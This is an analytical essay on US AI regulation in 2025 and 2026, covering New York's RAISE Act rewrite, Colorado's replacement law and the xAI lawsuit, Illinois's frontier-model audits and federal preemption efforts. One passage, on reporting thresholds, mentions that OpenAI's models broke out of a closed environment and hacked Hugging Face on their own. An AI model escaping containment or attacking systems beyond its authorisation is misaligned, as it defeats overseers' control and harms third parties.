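Other parts of the order depend on the missing list. States on it were to lose access to BEAD's "non-deployment" funds, the money left over after paying to build broadband networks. These funds total about $21 billion, roughly half the program. On 6 March NTIA, which runs BEAD, postponed its guidance on this money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). Stateside's *Broadband Funding Advances, Digital Equity Returns* (2026) later reported repeated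 delays and continued uncertainty about how Commerce would enforce the AI condition.

The order also required every agency to consider attaching a similar condition to its discretionary grants. A state that already had an offending law could still qualify by signing a binding agreement not to enforce it while the grant lasted. Abbott had been ready to do something similar in Texas six months earlier.

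Trump's order directed the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The FCC's 90-day deadline runs from the publication of Commerce's list, which apparently has not been published. Its chairman, Brendan Carr, nevertheless told Congress that the commission would open a proceeding and was "open-minded on where that goes", FedScoop reported.

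The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, also had until 11 March to explain when state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs" conflict with the federal ban on deception. In a proposal open for comment until 31 July, the FTC argued that a company may be deceiving customers if it secretly distorts its AI's answers for ideological ends. A state law that seems to compel such distortion, like Colorado's, is therefore "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme", according to the FTC (2026).

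This argument has a gap. Implied preemption requires a real conflict, and a company can usually avoid deceiving its customers by telling them what it has adjusted and why. It could then obey both the state law and the FTC Act.

### Legal force and practical pressure

The order did not void any state law. State AI laws stay enforceable unless a court or Congress acts, as ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) explains. Companies would still have had to comply with any state law that appeared on Commerce's list. The president can tell the Justice Department to sue, but a judge decides the case. Agencies can attach only the grant conditions that federal law permits, and the order's BEAD provision includes that limit.

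The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, objects that the administration is using agencies to do what Congress declined to do. A week after the order, EPIC and two other groups filed comments arguing that Congress had never given the FCC power to preempt state AI rules (EPIC, 2026). In July, EPIC called the FTC's proposal an "impermissible attempt" to get around the legislative process. It argued that obeying a consumer protection law does not deceive anyone, and that a company that breaks such a law is more likely to be deceiving its customers (EPIC, 2026).

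EPIC's argument about the limits of agency power is strong. The order could still influence states even if the administration doesn't win in court, because a legislature might drop a bill to avoid a lawsuit or protect a grant. Axios reported that the White House called legislators in Republican states about bills it disliked. Even so, Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum said legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, according to *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News in June.

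That report found no sign that the White House had gone to court against a state AI law or withheld money from a state. It missed one case, a lawsuit against Colorado's AI Act that the Justice Department had joined that spring. The task force did not need Commerce's list to join the lawsuit, since the order lets it choose its own targets.

The White House finished one part of the order on 20 March 2026, when it published a four-page legislative framework. In it, the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws at odds with its policy and to pass federal protections for children, intellectual property and free speech. The framework was a more complete proposal than the moratorium because it paired preemption with federal rules. But Axios called it more a list of priorities than a concrete plan, and it had no legal force without a statute.

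The order had barred the White House from using this framework to ask Congress to preempt otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, on data center infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms) or on a state's own use of AI. These exemptions restrict the recommendation to Congress, and nothing in the order applies them to the task force, so they are narrower than some summaries suggest. None of them covers a frontier safety law like the one New York was about to enact.

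### The RAISE Act from June to March

The New York legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025, while the moratorium was still before Congress. Two Democrats, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, sponsored it. In the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (2025), Gounardes compared the bill to requiring seatbelts and airbags in cars.

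The bill then remained pending for six months while technology companies and investors lobbied against it. Its sponsors later said opponents had spent millions trying to kill or weaken it. Leading the Future, a political group funded partly by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced a campaign against Bores, who was running for Congress.

Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, proposed to replace most of the bill with the text of California's SB 53. She and the legislature settled on a compromise, and on 19 December, eight days after Trump's order, she signed the bill's June text on condition that legislators replace it through a chapter amendment. In her approval memo, she complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements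 for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

New York's legislative calendar explains the date of the signature better than Trump's order does. LegiPlex's *New York Senate Bill S06953* (2025) dates the bill's enrollment, the last step before a governor's decision, to 9 December, two days before the order. A New York governor generally has ten days, not counting Sundays, to act on a bill once it arrives.

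The March framework came too late to shape the final law. On the day Hochul signed the original act in 2025, its sponsors were already describing the main terms of the later amendment, including its lower penalties, in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025). Gounardes introduced the amendment, S 8828, on 8 January 2026. It passed the second chamber on 11 March and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

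### What changed between the two texts

The June version appears in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) and the final one in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

| Subject | June 2025 text | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Those that had trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on computing for such models | All frontier developers, with most duties falling on those with revenue above $500 million |
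| Models | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs, or distilled from such a model for over $5 million | Over 10^26 operations, at any cost |
| Scale of harm | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident |
| Release of a model | Banned if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban |
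| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start date | 90 days after becoming law | 1 January 2027 |

Distillation means using a large model's output to train a smaller one with similar abilities. The final text no longer has a separate rule for distilled models, so the law does not cover one that stays under the computing threshold. The final text also defines large developers by revenue instead of spending, so a well-funded laboratory with little income could train a very powerful model and still avoid the duties of a large developer.

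The most important provision removed was the ban on unreasonably risky releases. Under the June text, the attorney general could have sought a court order to stop a release before anyone was hurt. Hochul's objection that the ban was not specific enough had some merit, since neither the bill nor any industry standard defined an "unreasonable" risk. However, courts apply similar standards to other dangerous products. The final law instead requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, as California's does, and its enforcement section mentions only civil penalties, not court orders.

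The definition of a reportable incident also became much narrower. The June text covered a serious failure of a model's controls, or a model acting without a user's request, if this gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", whether or not anyone was injured. The final law copies California's definition, which generally requires a death, an injury or an actual catastrophe, except in some cases of deception by a model.

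California did not require OpenAI to report its accidental attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, because the attack fell below the state's threshold. The June 2025 version of RAISE probably would have required a report, since OpenAI's models broke out of a closed environment and hacked another company on their own. That version would have been in force by then, because it was due to take effect on 19 March 2026, 90 days after Hochul signed it. On a literal count, it did apply for eight days, until she signed the amendment that postponed the law to 2027.

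Some accounts exaggerate what the amendment removed. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists an annual outside audit and a section protecting whistleblowers among the deletions. Neither was in the bill the legislature passed in June, so both probably come from an earlier draft. The final law does lack the whistleblower protections that California has.

### The new office

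New York goes further than California in setting up a regulator. The final law creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, the state agency that supervises banks and insurers. The office will receive incident reports and confidential summaries of the risks from companies' internal use of their models. It will publish an annual report starting in 2028. Large developers will pay the office's costs.

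A large developer must give the office a disclosure statement and pay its share before it builds or runs a frontier model in New York. The statement names the company's contacts and main owners, and the company must renew it at least every two years. The requirement resembles a license, except that the law does not give the office power to reject a filing because a model is dangerous. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is trivial for a company of this size.

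The office's power to write rules may matter more, and Cooley notes that California's law gives its agency no similar authority. The office can consider additional reporting and publication requirements, such as information about what happened after an incident. New York could therefore ask for more as it learns from the first reports, without new legislation, though it could not use a rule to restore the ban on risky releases.

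### One incident, two deadlines

Suppose a large developer loses control of a frontier model running warehouse equipment, and two workers are injured. Both states' laws apply. By 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, the company's engineers have seen enough in the logs to believe that the model was responsible. They confirm it on Friday 5 March.

In New York the 72 hours can start when a developer learns facts that support a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. The report would then be due by 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March, a day before the engineers are certain. The law also mentions 72 hours from a "determination", and it does not specify which deadline applies when the two differ. The company might argue for the later one, but the sponsors said that a reasonable belief was enough to require a report.

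California allows 15 days from "discovering" the incident, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The report would be due on 16 March if discovery means Monday's reasonable belief, or on 20 March if it means Friday's confirmation. New York would learn of the incident 12 to 16 days before California. If the model still posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the 24-hour deadline would apply in both states.

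A company that misses the deadline could owe up to $1 million in each state, and up to $3 million in New York for a later violation. If the model had damaged only some shelving, neither state would normally require a report. Both states require reports of the same kinds of incident, but New York requires them sooner.

### Why New York moved to California's text

The sponsors blame industry pressure for the attempts to weaken the bill, and that explanation fits most of the changes. The changes removed the release ban, cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent and delayed the start date by more than nine months. The delay is especially hard to explain as an effort to match California, whose law had been in force since 1 January 2026, although the new office did need time to prepare. But the sponsors are not neutral, and the lobbying does not prove that Hochul acted because of it. She said she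 objected to the bill because it was too vague.

Direct evidence also suggests that Hochul wanted a shared standard. When she signed the bill, she said that it built on California's framework and created a common benchmark for the leading technology states while the federal government lagged behind. That is a reason to copy California, but it is weaker evidence that she wanted to protect the law from Trump, because a common standard also saves companies money. A defensive motive is plausible because the leaked draft order had made the federal threat public a month earlier, but the evidence for it is mainly this timing.

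If New York copied California's text as a defense, it did so only in part. The two laws differ on reporting deadlines, ownership disclosures and rulemaking power, and the administration can still call these differences a patchwork. Copying also carries a legal risk, because a court ruling that California's disclosure duties violate the First Amendment would be a strong precedent against New York's.

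Industry pressure better explains why the RAISE Act became weaker, while California's law explains the form of the compromise. That law was a finished text that the largest developers already had to follow, so it was hard for them to call the same duties unworkable in New York.

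## Colorado's replacement law, Illinois's audits and the federal bills, April to December 2026

Colorado's 2024 act, the only state law that Trump's order singled out, was due to take effect on 30 June 2026. On 9 April xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, asked a federal court in Denver to stop Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, from enforcing it. The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side on 24 April. On 14 May Colorado repealed the act and replaced it with a narrower one. Coloradans had been working on a replacement since long before the suit, so the timing alone doesn't show that federal pressure caused the repeal.

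### The case against the 2024 act

xAI brought six constitutional claims, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. It argued, among other things, that the act compelled speech, burdened interstate commerce, was too vague and denied people equal protection of the laws. The company had tried something similar in California, where it sued in December 2025 over AB 2013, a law requiring developers to disclose information about their training data. A district court refused to block that law, and xAI's appeal was pending in late April, according to Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026), in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

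The Justice Department's complaint was narrower than xAI's and relied on equal protection alone. The department first argued that the act compelled discrimination, because a company that feared liability for a statistical gap between groups would adjust its system to close the gap and would therefore be treating people according to race or sex. That prediction doesn't hold in every case. The lender in the Texas example could close its gap by no longer counting how long applicants have lived at their address, and it would then apply the same rule to everyone.

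The department also argued that the act authorized discrimination, because its definition of algorithmic discrimination excluded systems used only to widen a pool of applicants or customers to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. This argument has more support in the act's wording. But widening a pool is different from selecting people from it by race, and a court might have struck down the exemption and kept the rest of the act.

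The department argued that the act violated the Constitution, not that it conflicted with a federal statute or regulation, so the accounts that call the intervention a preemption case are wrong. A victory would threaten state laws with similar provisions on discrimination, but it would not establish that federal law displaces state AI laws in general. Arguing equal protection also made it easier to intervene, because the Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives the United States an unconditional right to join an equal protection case that the attorney general certifies as important. The judge cited that right when he let the department join.

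In its press statement, the department did not mention the AI Litigation Task Force that Trump's order had created. Cooper and colleagues nevertheless thought that the order could well have led to the intervention. The complaint's criticisms of the act also closely match those in the order.

### What the 27 April order suspended

Colorado agreed to delay enforcing the act. Weiser and the Justice Department jointly asked for a pause, xAI did not oppose it, and a magistrate judge granted it on 27 April. The judge made no finding against the act, but wrote that a stay would save the parties the cost of litigating and serve the public interest.

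The order forbids Weiser to begin enforcement or an investigation over violations of the 2024 act or of any replacement enacted in the same legislative session. It covers violations "that occurred or may occur on or before 14 days after" the court rules on a request for a preliminary injunction, which would block enforcement while the case continues. Read literally, this means Weiser could never punish a violation from that period, even after the order expires.

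xAI had not yet made that request, and commentators disagree about when it must. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) gives a deadline of 11 June, 28 days after the governor signed the replacement. But it quotes the order with an ellipsis in the crucial place. The full text requires the motion within 28 days after "final adoption of rulemaking" for the 2024 act or any law that replaces it. The period therefore runs from the adoption of the attorney general's rules, not from the signing of the new law. The docket supports this reading, since it showed no motion as of 16 November and no sign that anyone thought xAI had missed a deadline.

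If Weiser adopted final rules on 15 December, for example, xAI would have until 12 January 2027 to file, and the protection from enforcement would last until 14 days after the court ruled. Colorado's new law will therefore almost certainly take effect on 1 January before its only enforcer can act.

It is less clear whether companies other than xAI can rely on the order. Cooper and colleagues describe an agreement not to enforce the act against xAI, but the order itself is not limited to xAI. Other companies therefore have a good argument that it covers them too, but ignoring the act on that basis would carry some risk.

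### SB 26-189

Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored the 2024 act, was also a lead sponsor of its replacement, SB 26-189. Legislators introduced the bill on 1 May, and it passed the Senate on 7 May and the House on 9 May, according to FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May.

Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* (2026) notes that the new law drops the duty of reasonable care, the risk management programs and the impact assessments. The law also drops the definition of algorithmic discrimination, along with the diversity exemption that the Justice Department attacked. It now mainly requires a company to tell people how it reached a decision and to give them a chance to contest it.

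The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to ADMT that "materially influences" a consequential decision. The software's output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people. A company that uses such a system (a deployer) has these main duties:

- **Before the decision,** give people a clear notice that it uses ADMT. A prominent public notice, such as a link on an application page, is enough.
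- **Within 30 days after an adverse outcome,** describe the decision and the system's role in plain language, and explain how to get more information and what rights the person has.
- **On request,** explain how to obtain and correct inaccurate personal data, and offer human review "to the extent commercially reasonable."

The reviewer must have the training and authority to overturn the decision, must look at the underlying evidence and may not default to the software's output. Adverse outcomes include rejections and offers on much worse terms, such as a price high enough to keep someone from getting insurance. Developers must tell deployers what a system is for, what kinds of data went into it and where it should not be used. Developers and deployers must both keep records for three years.

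The law exempts most health care providers and health insurers from nearly all of these duties, except in decisions about employment. Insurers that already comply with Colorado's insurance rules on algorithms count as compliant in their insurance business. A lender can use the notice that federal credit law already requires if it also contains the information Colorado requires. Small companies have no general exemption.

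Only the attorney general can enforce the law. If he thinks a violation is curable, he must give the company notice and 60 days to fix it, though he can skip this for knowing or repeated violations. The requirement to offer a cure period expires in 2030. The legislature gave his department $46,190 to carry out the law in its first budget year, assuming it would need 0.4 of an additional employee. That is very little for a law that covers hiring, lending, housing and education.

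### An applicant ranked low

Suppose a large Denver employer receives 400 applications for ten jobs. Software ranks them, and a recruiter reads only the top 40. One applicant ranks 212th. The software gives a low score to anyone who has been out of work for long, and it has wrongly recorded that she left her last job in 2022 instead of 2024.

Both laws would cover this ranking, because it determines whose application the recruiter reads. Under the 2024 act, the employer would have had to tell her about the system, give the main reasons for her rejection, let her correct the wrong date and offer an appeal, with human review where technically feasible. Under SB 26-189, the employer can give notice through a link on its careers page, and must tell her within 30 days of rejecting her what part the software played. As under the 2024 act, she can then have the date corrected and ask a person to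 reconsider. The employer might argue that reviewing hundreds of rejected applicants is not commercially reasonable, a phrase the statute does not define.

If instead the date was right and she had spent the two years caring for a child, there would be no data to correct, and the law does not entitle her to a correction of the score itself. A human reviewer might still advance her application. But the scoring rule probably also lowers the scores of many other women who took time off for children, and SB 26-189 does not require anyone to look for that pattern. The 2024 act would have required the employer to consider it in a yearly impact assessment. She could sue under the state's older anti-discrimination law, but she would first have to find the pattern herself.

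The new law therefore deals fairly well with mistakes about one person but poorly with a system that is accurate about individuals and unfair to a group. Supporters can answer that older civil rights laws already prohibit discrimination and that the assessments would have burdened every employer to catch some of them. That answer is weaker when the people harmed have no practical way to see a pattern of discrimination.

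California's rules on automated decisions also take effect on 1 January 2027. They cover fewer systems than Colorado's because they apply only to software that substantially replaces human judgment (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). An employer could fall outside California's rules if its recruiter understood the software's ranking of applicants, read every application and had the authority to depart from the ranking, but Colorado's rules might still apply. Where California's rules apply, they often go further than Colorado's and give people a way to opt out.

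### How much the lawsuit mattered

Polis asked legislators to revise the 2024 act on the day he signed it. Negotiations nearly produced a deal in August 2025. A working group he had convened had published its replacement framework online by 1 April 2026, eight days before xAI sued. The framework already used the term ADMT, and Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework* describes provisions that reappear in SB 26-189, including the combined notice for lenders and the three-year record-keeping requirement.

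The new law also resolves the dispute that ended the August deal, over a developer's liability when another business uses its system to discriminate. In a suit under state anti-discrimination law, a court must decide how much of the fault belongs to the developer and how much to the deployer. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system as the developer intended or advertised. Neither can use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination to the other. These terms are the kind of compromise that local negotiators had been looking for, and they don't respond to the Justice Department's complaint.

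Local circumstances also explain the timing of SB 26-189. The legislative session was ending, and without a new law the old one would have taken effect on 30 June. The court order of 27 April anticipated replacement legislation four days before the bill was introduced.

The lawsuit probably still made an agreement easier to pass, but had little effect on its contents. Davis Wright Tremaine lists it among the causes of the rewrite, along with pressure from industry, and it gave supporters of the old act a reason to compromise, since they now risked losing in court. The working group's framework appeared months after Trump's order attacked the act, so federal pressure may have affected the negotiations before xAI sued. But the evidence that the lawsuit or federal pressure mattered is mostly timing, while the evidence for the local causes includes Polis's own request in 2024 and a written proposal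 that predates the suit.

### The October hearing

The law requires the attorney general to adopt rules on explanations, correction and human review by 1 January 2027. Weiser's office proposed rules on 11 August and asked the public to choose between two tests for when a tool materially influences a decision, according to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026). The office published a revised draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October.

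Business groups asked for changes and more time. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) set out the US Chamber of Commerce's request for at least twelve months between the final rules and the start of companies' duties. Weiser's office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Crenshaw objected that this promise was not binding, which is a fair complaint, particularly as Weiser's successor could take a different view.

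The main technical dispute is over a presumption in the October draft that software influenced a decision if its output concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed it and the outcome was consistent with it. Crenshaw argued that this confuses correlation with causation, since a careful recruiter may reach the same conclusion independently. That is true, but the draft lets the employer rebut the presumption by showing that the recruiter reviewed substantial other information. It makes sense for the employer to carry this burden because it has the records and a rejected applicant does not. The Chamber has a stronger case against a rule that would make companies name every source of personal data, including sources that only their vendors deal with. The statute does require disclosure of "sources", but a deployer may not know all of them.

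Consumer groups thought the draft was too weak. EPIC, which testified at the hearing, warned that many of the rules would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility" for the harm they cause.

The hearing did not settle these disputes, and Weiser's office does not appear to have announced final rules by early December. Without them, the law's duties would still begin on 1 January, with less guidance on how to meet them. Davis Polk treats the law's start as conditional on finished rules, but the statute contains no such condition.

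### Illinois adds an audit

On 6 July 2026 Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the state House had passed unanimously. It requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, a requirement California and New York had declined to impose. Most of the law follows those states' model, with published safety frameworks for catastrophic risks and penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audits begin a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

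*Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) explains that the auditor checks whether a company has complied with its own framework. These audits provide a routine way to find violations, which California's law lacks. For example, an auditor with access to OpenAI's records could establish whether the company had the safeguards its framework required when it ran its hacking tests.

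However, the audit does not test whether the framework is good. Suppose one developer promises outside testing before every release and skips it once, while another promises only to "consider" such testing and never does any. The first would fail its audit and the second would pass, so the audits could encourage companies to write vaguer promises. The company also hires the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to please its client, as in financial auditing. California's new certification system for AI assessors may help if Illinois auditors join it.

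Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed SB 315. OpenAI's leaders had opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, which also included yearly outside audits, so the endorsement suggests how far the industry's position had moved. The companies may also have found the audits easier to support because they write the standards they are audited against, and they may have had little to lose from a bill that repeats most of a California law they already have to follow. The endorsements make it harder to argue that the audits are unworkable for the companies that will have to undergo them.

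Dougherty (2026) reported that Illinois lawmakers estimated their state, California and New York account for about 40 percent of the US AI market. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), the three states have created "essentially a national framework". That is roughly right in practice, because a developer will rarely write a separate safety framework for each state, but the three statutes still set different deadlines and duties. Illinois adopted a stricter requirement than either of the other states despite Trump's order.

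Despite the pressure on them, states also began regulating new, narrower subjects in 2026. Colorado's Chatbot Safety Act, HB 26-1263, which also starts on 1 January 2027, requires chatbot operators to estimate users' ages, protect teenagers from sexual content and simulated emotional dependence, and have a procedure for users at risk of suicide, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* (2026). Since 1 October, Connecticut employers that file the notices federal law requires before mass layoffs have had to disclose whether AI played a part in the layoffs, according to Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026).

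### Preemption in Washington after the midterms

The FTC proposed its policy statement on truthful outputs on 1 July, seven weeks after Colorado repealed its 2024 act, the obvious target. The FTC's theory barely applies to the replacement law, SB 26-189, which requires companies to explain decisions and correct personal data but does not require them to change a model's scores. It applies even less to the Illinois audits.

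Only Congress could override these laws all at once. On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft federal AI bill that would preempt state law for three years. The draft differed from the 2025 moratorium in two politically important ways. It had a Democratic co-author, and its preemption would last three years instead of ten. The draft's successor was the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925.

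If Congress had enacted a three-year pause at the start of 2027, it would have lasted until 2030. The pause would have suspended the first two years of Illinois audits if it had covered the frontier laws. Whether that was a good trade would depend on what the federal law required of developers in the meantime.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterms. On 19 November Trahan called for a federal floor, which would let Illinois keep its audits and New York its 72-hour deadline even if the federal law had neither. A federal ceiling would then eliminate both. Judging only by the timing, the election may explain her new position, since a Democrat who wanted a federal law in June needed Republican votes to get it through the House and from January will need fewer of them.

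Unless the FRONTIER Act becomes law before the current Congress ends in early January, it will expire and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. The new majority can block a bill that bars states from setting stricter rules, but Trump can veto one that sets minimum standards and lets states go further. Overriding his veto would take a two-thirds vote in both houses. Unless the two sides compromise, the state laws that take effect on 1 January will stay in force.
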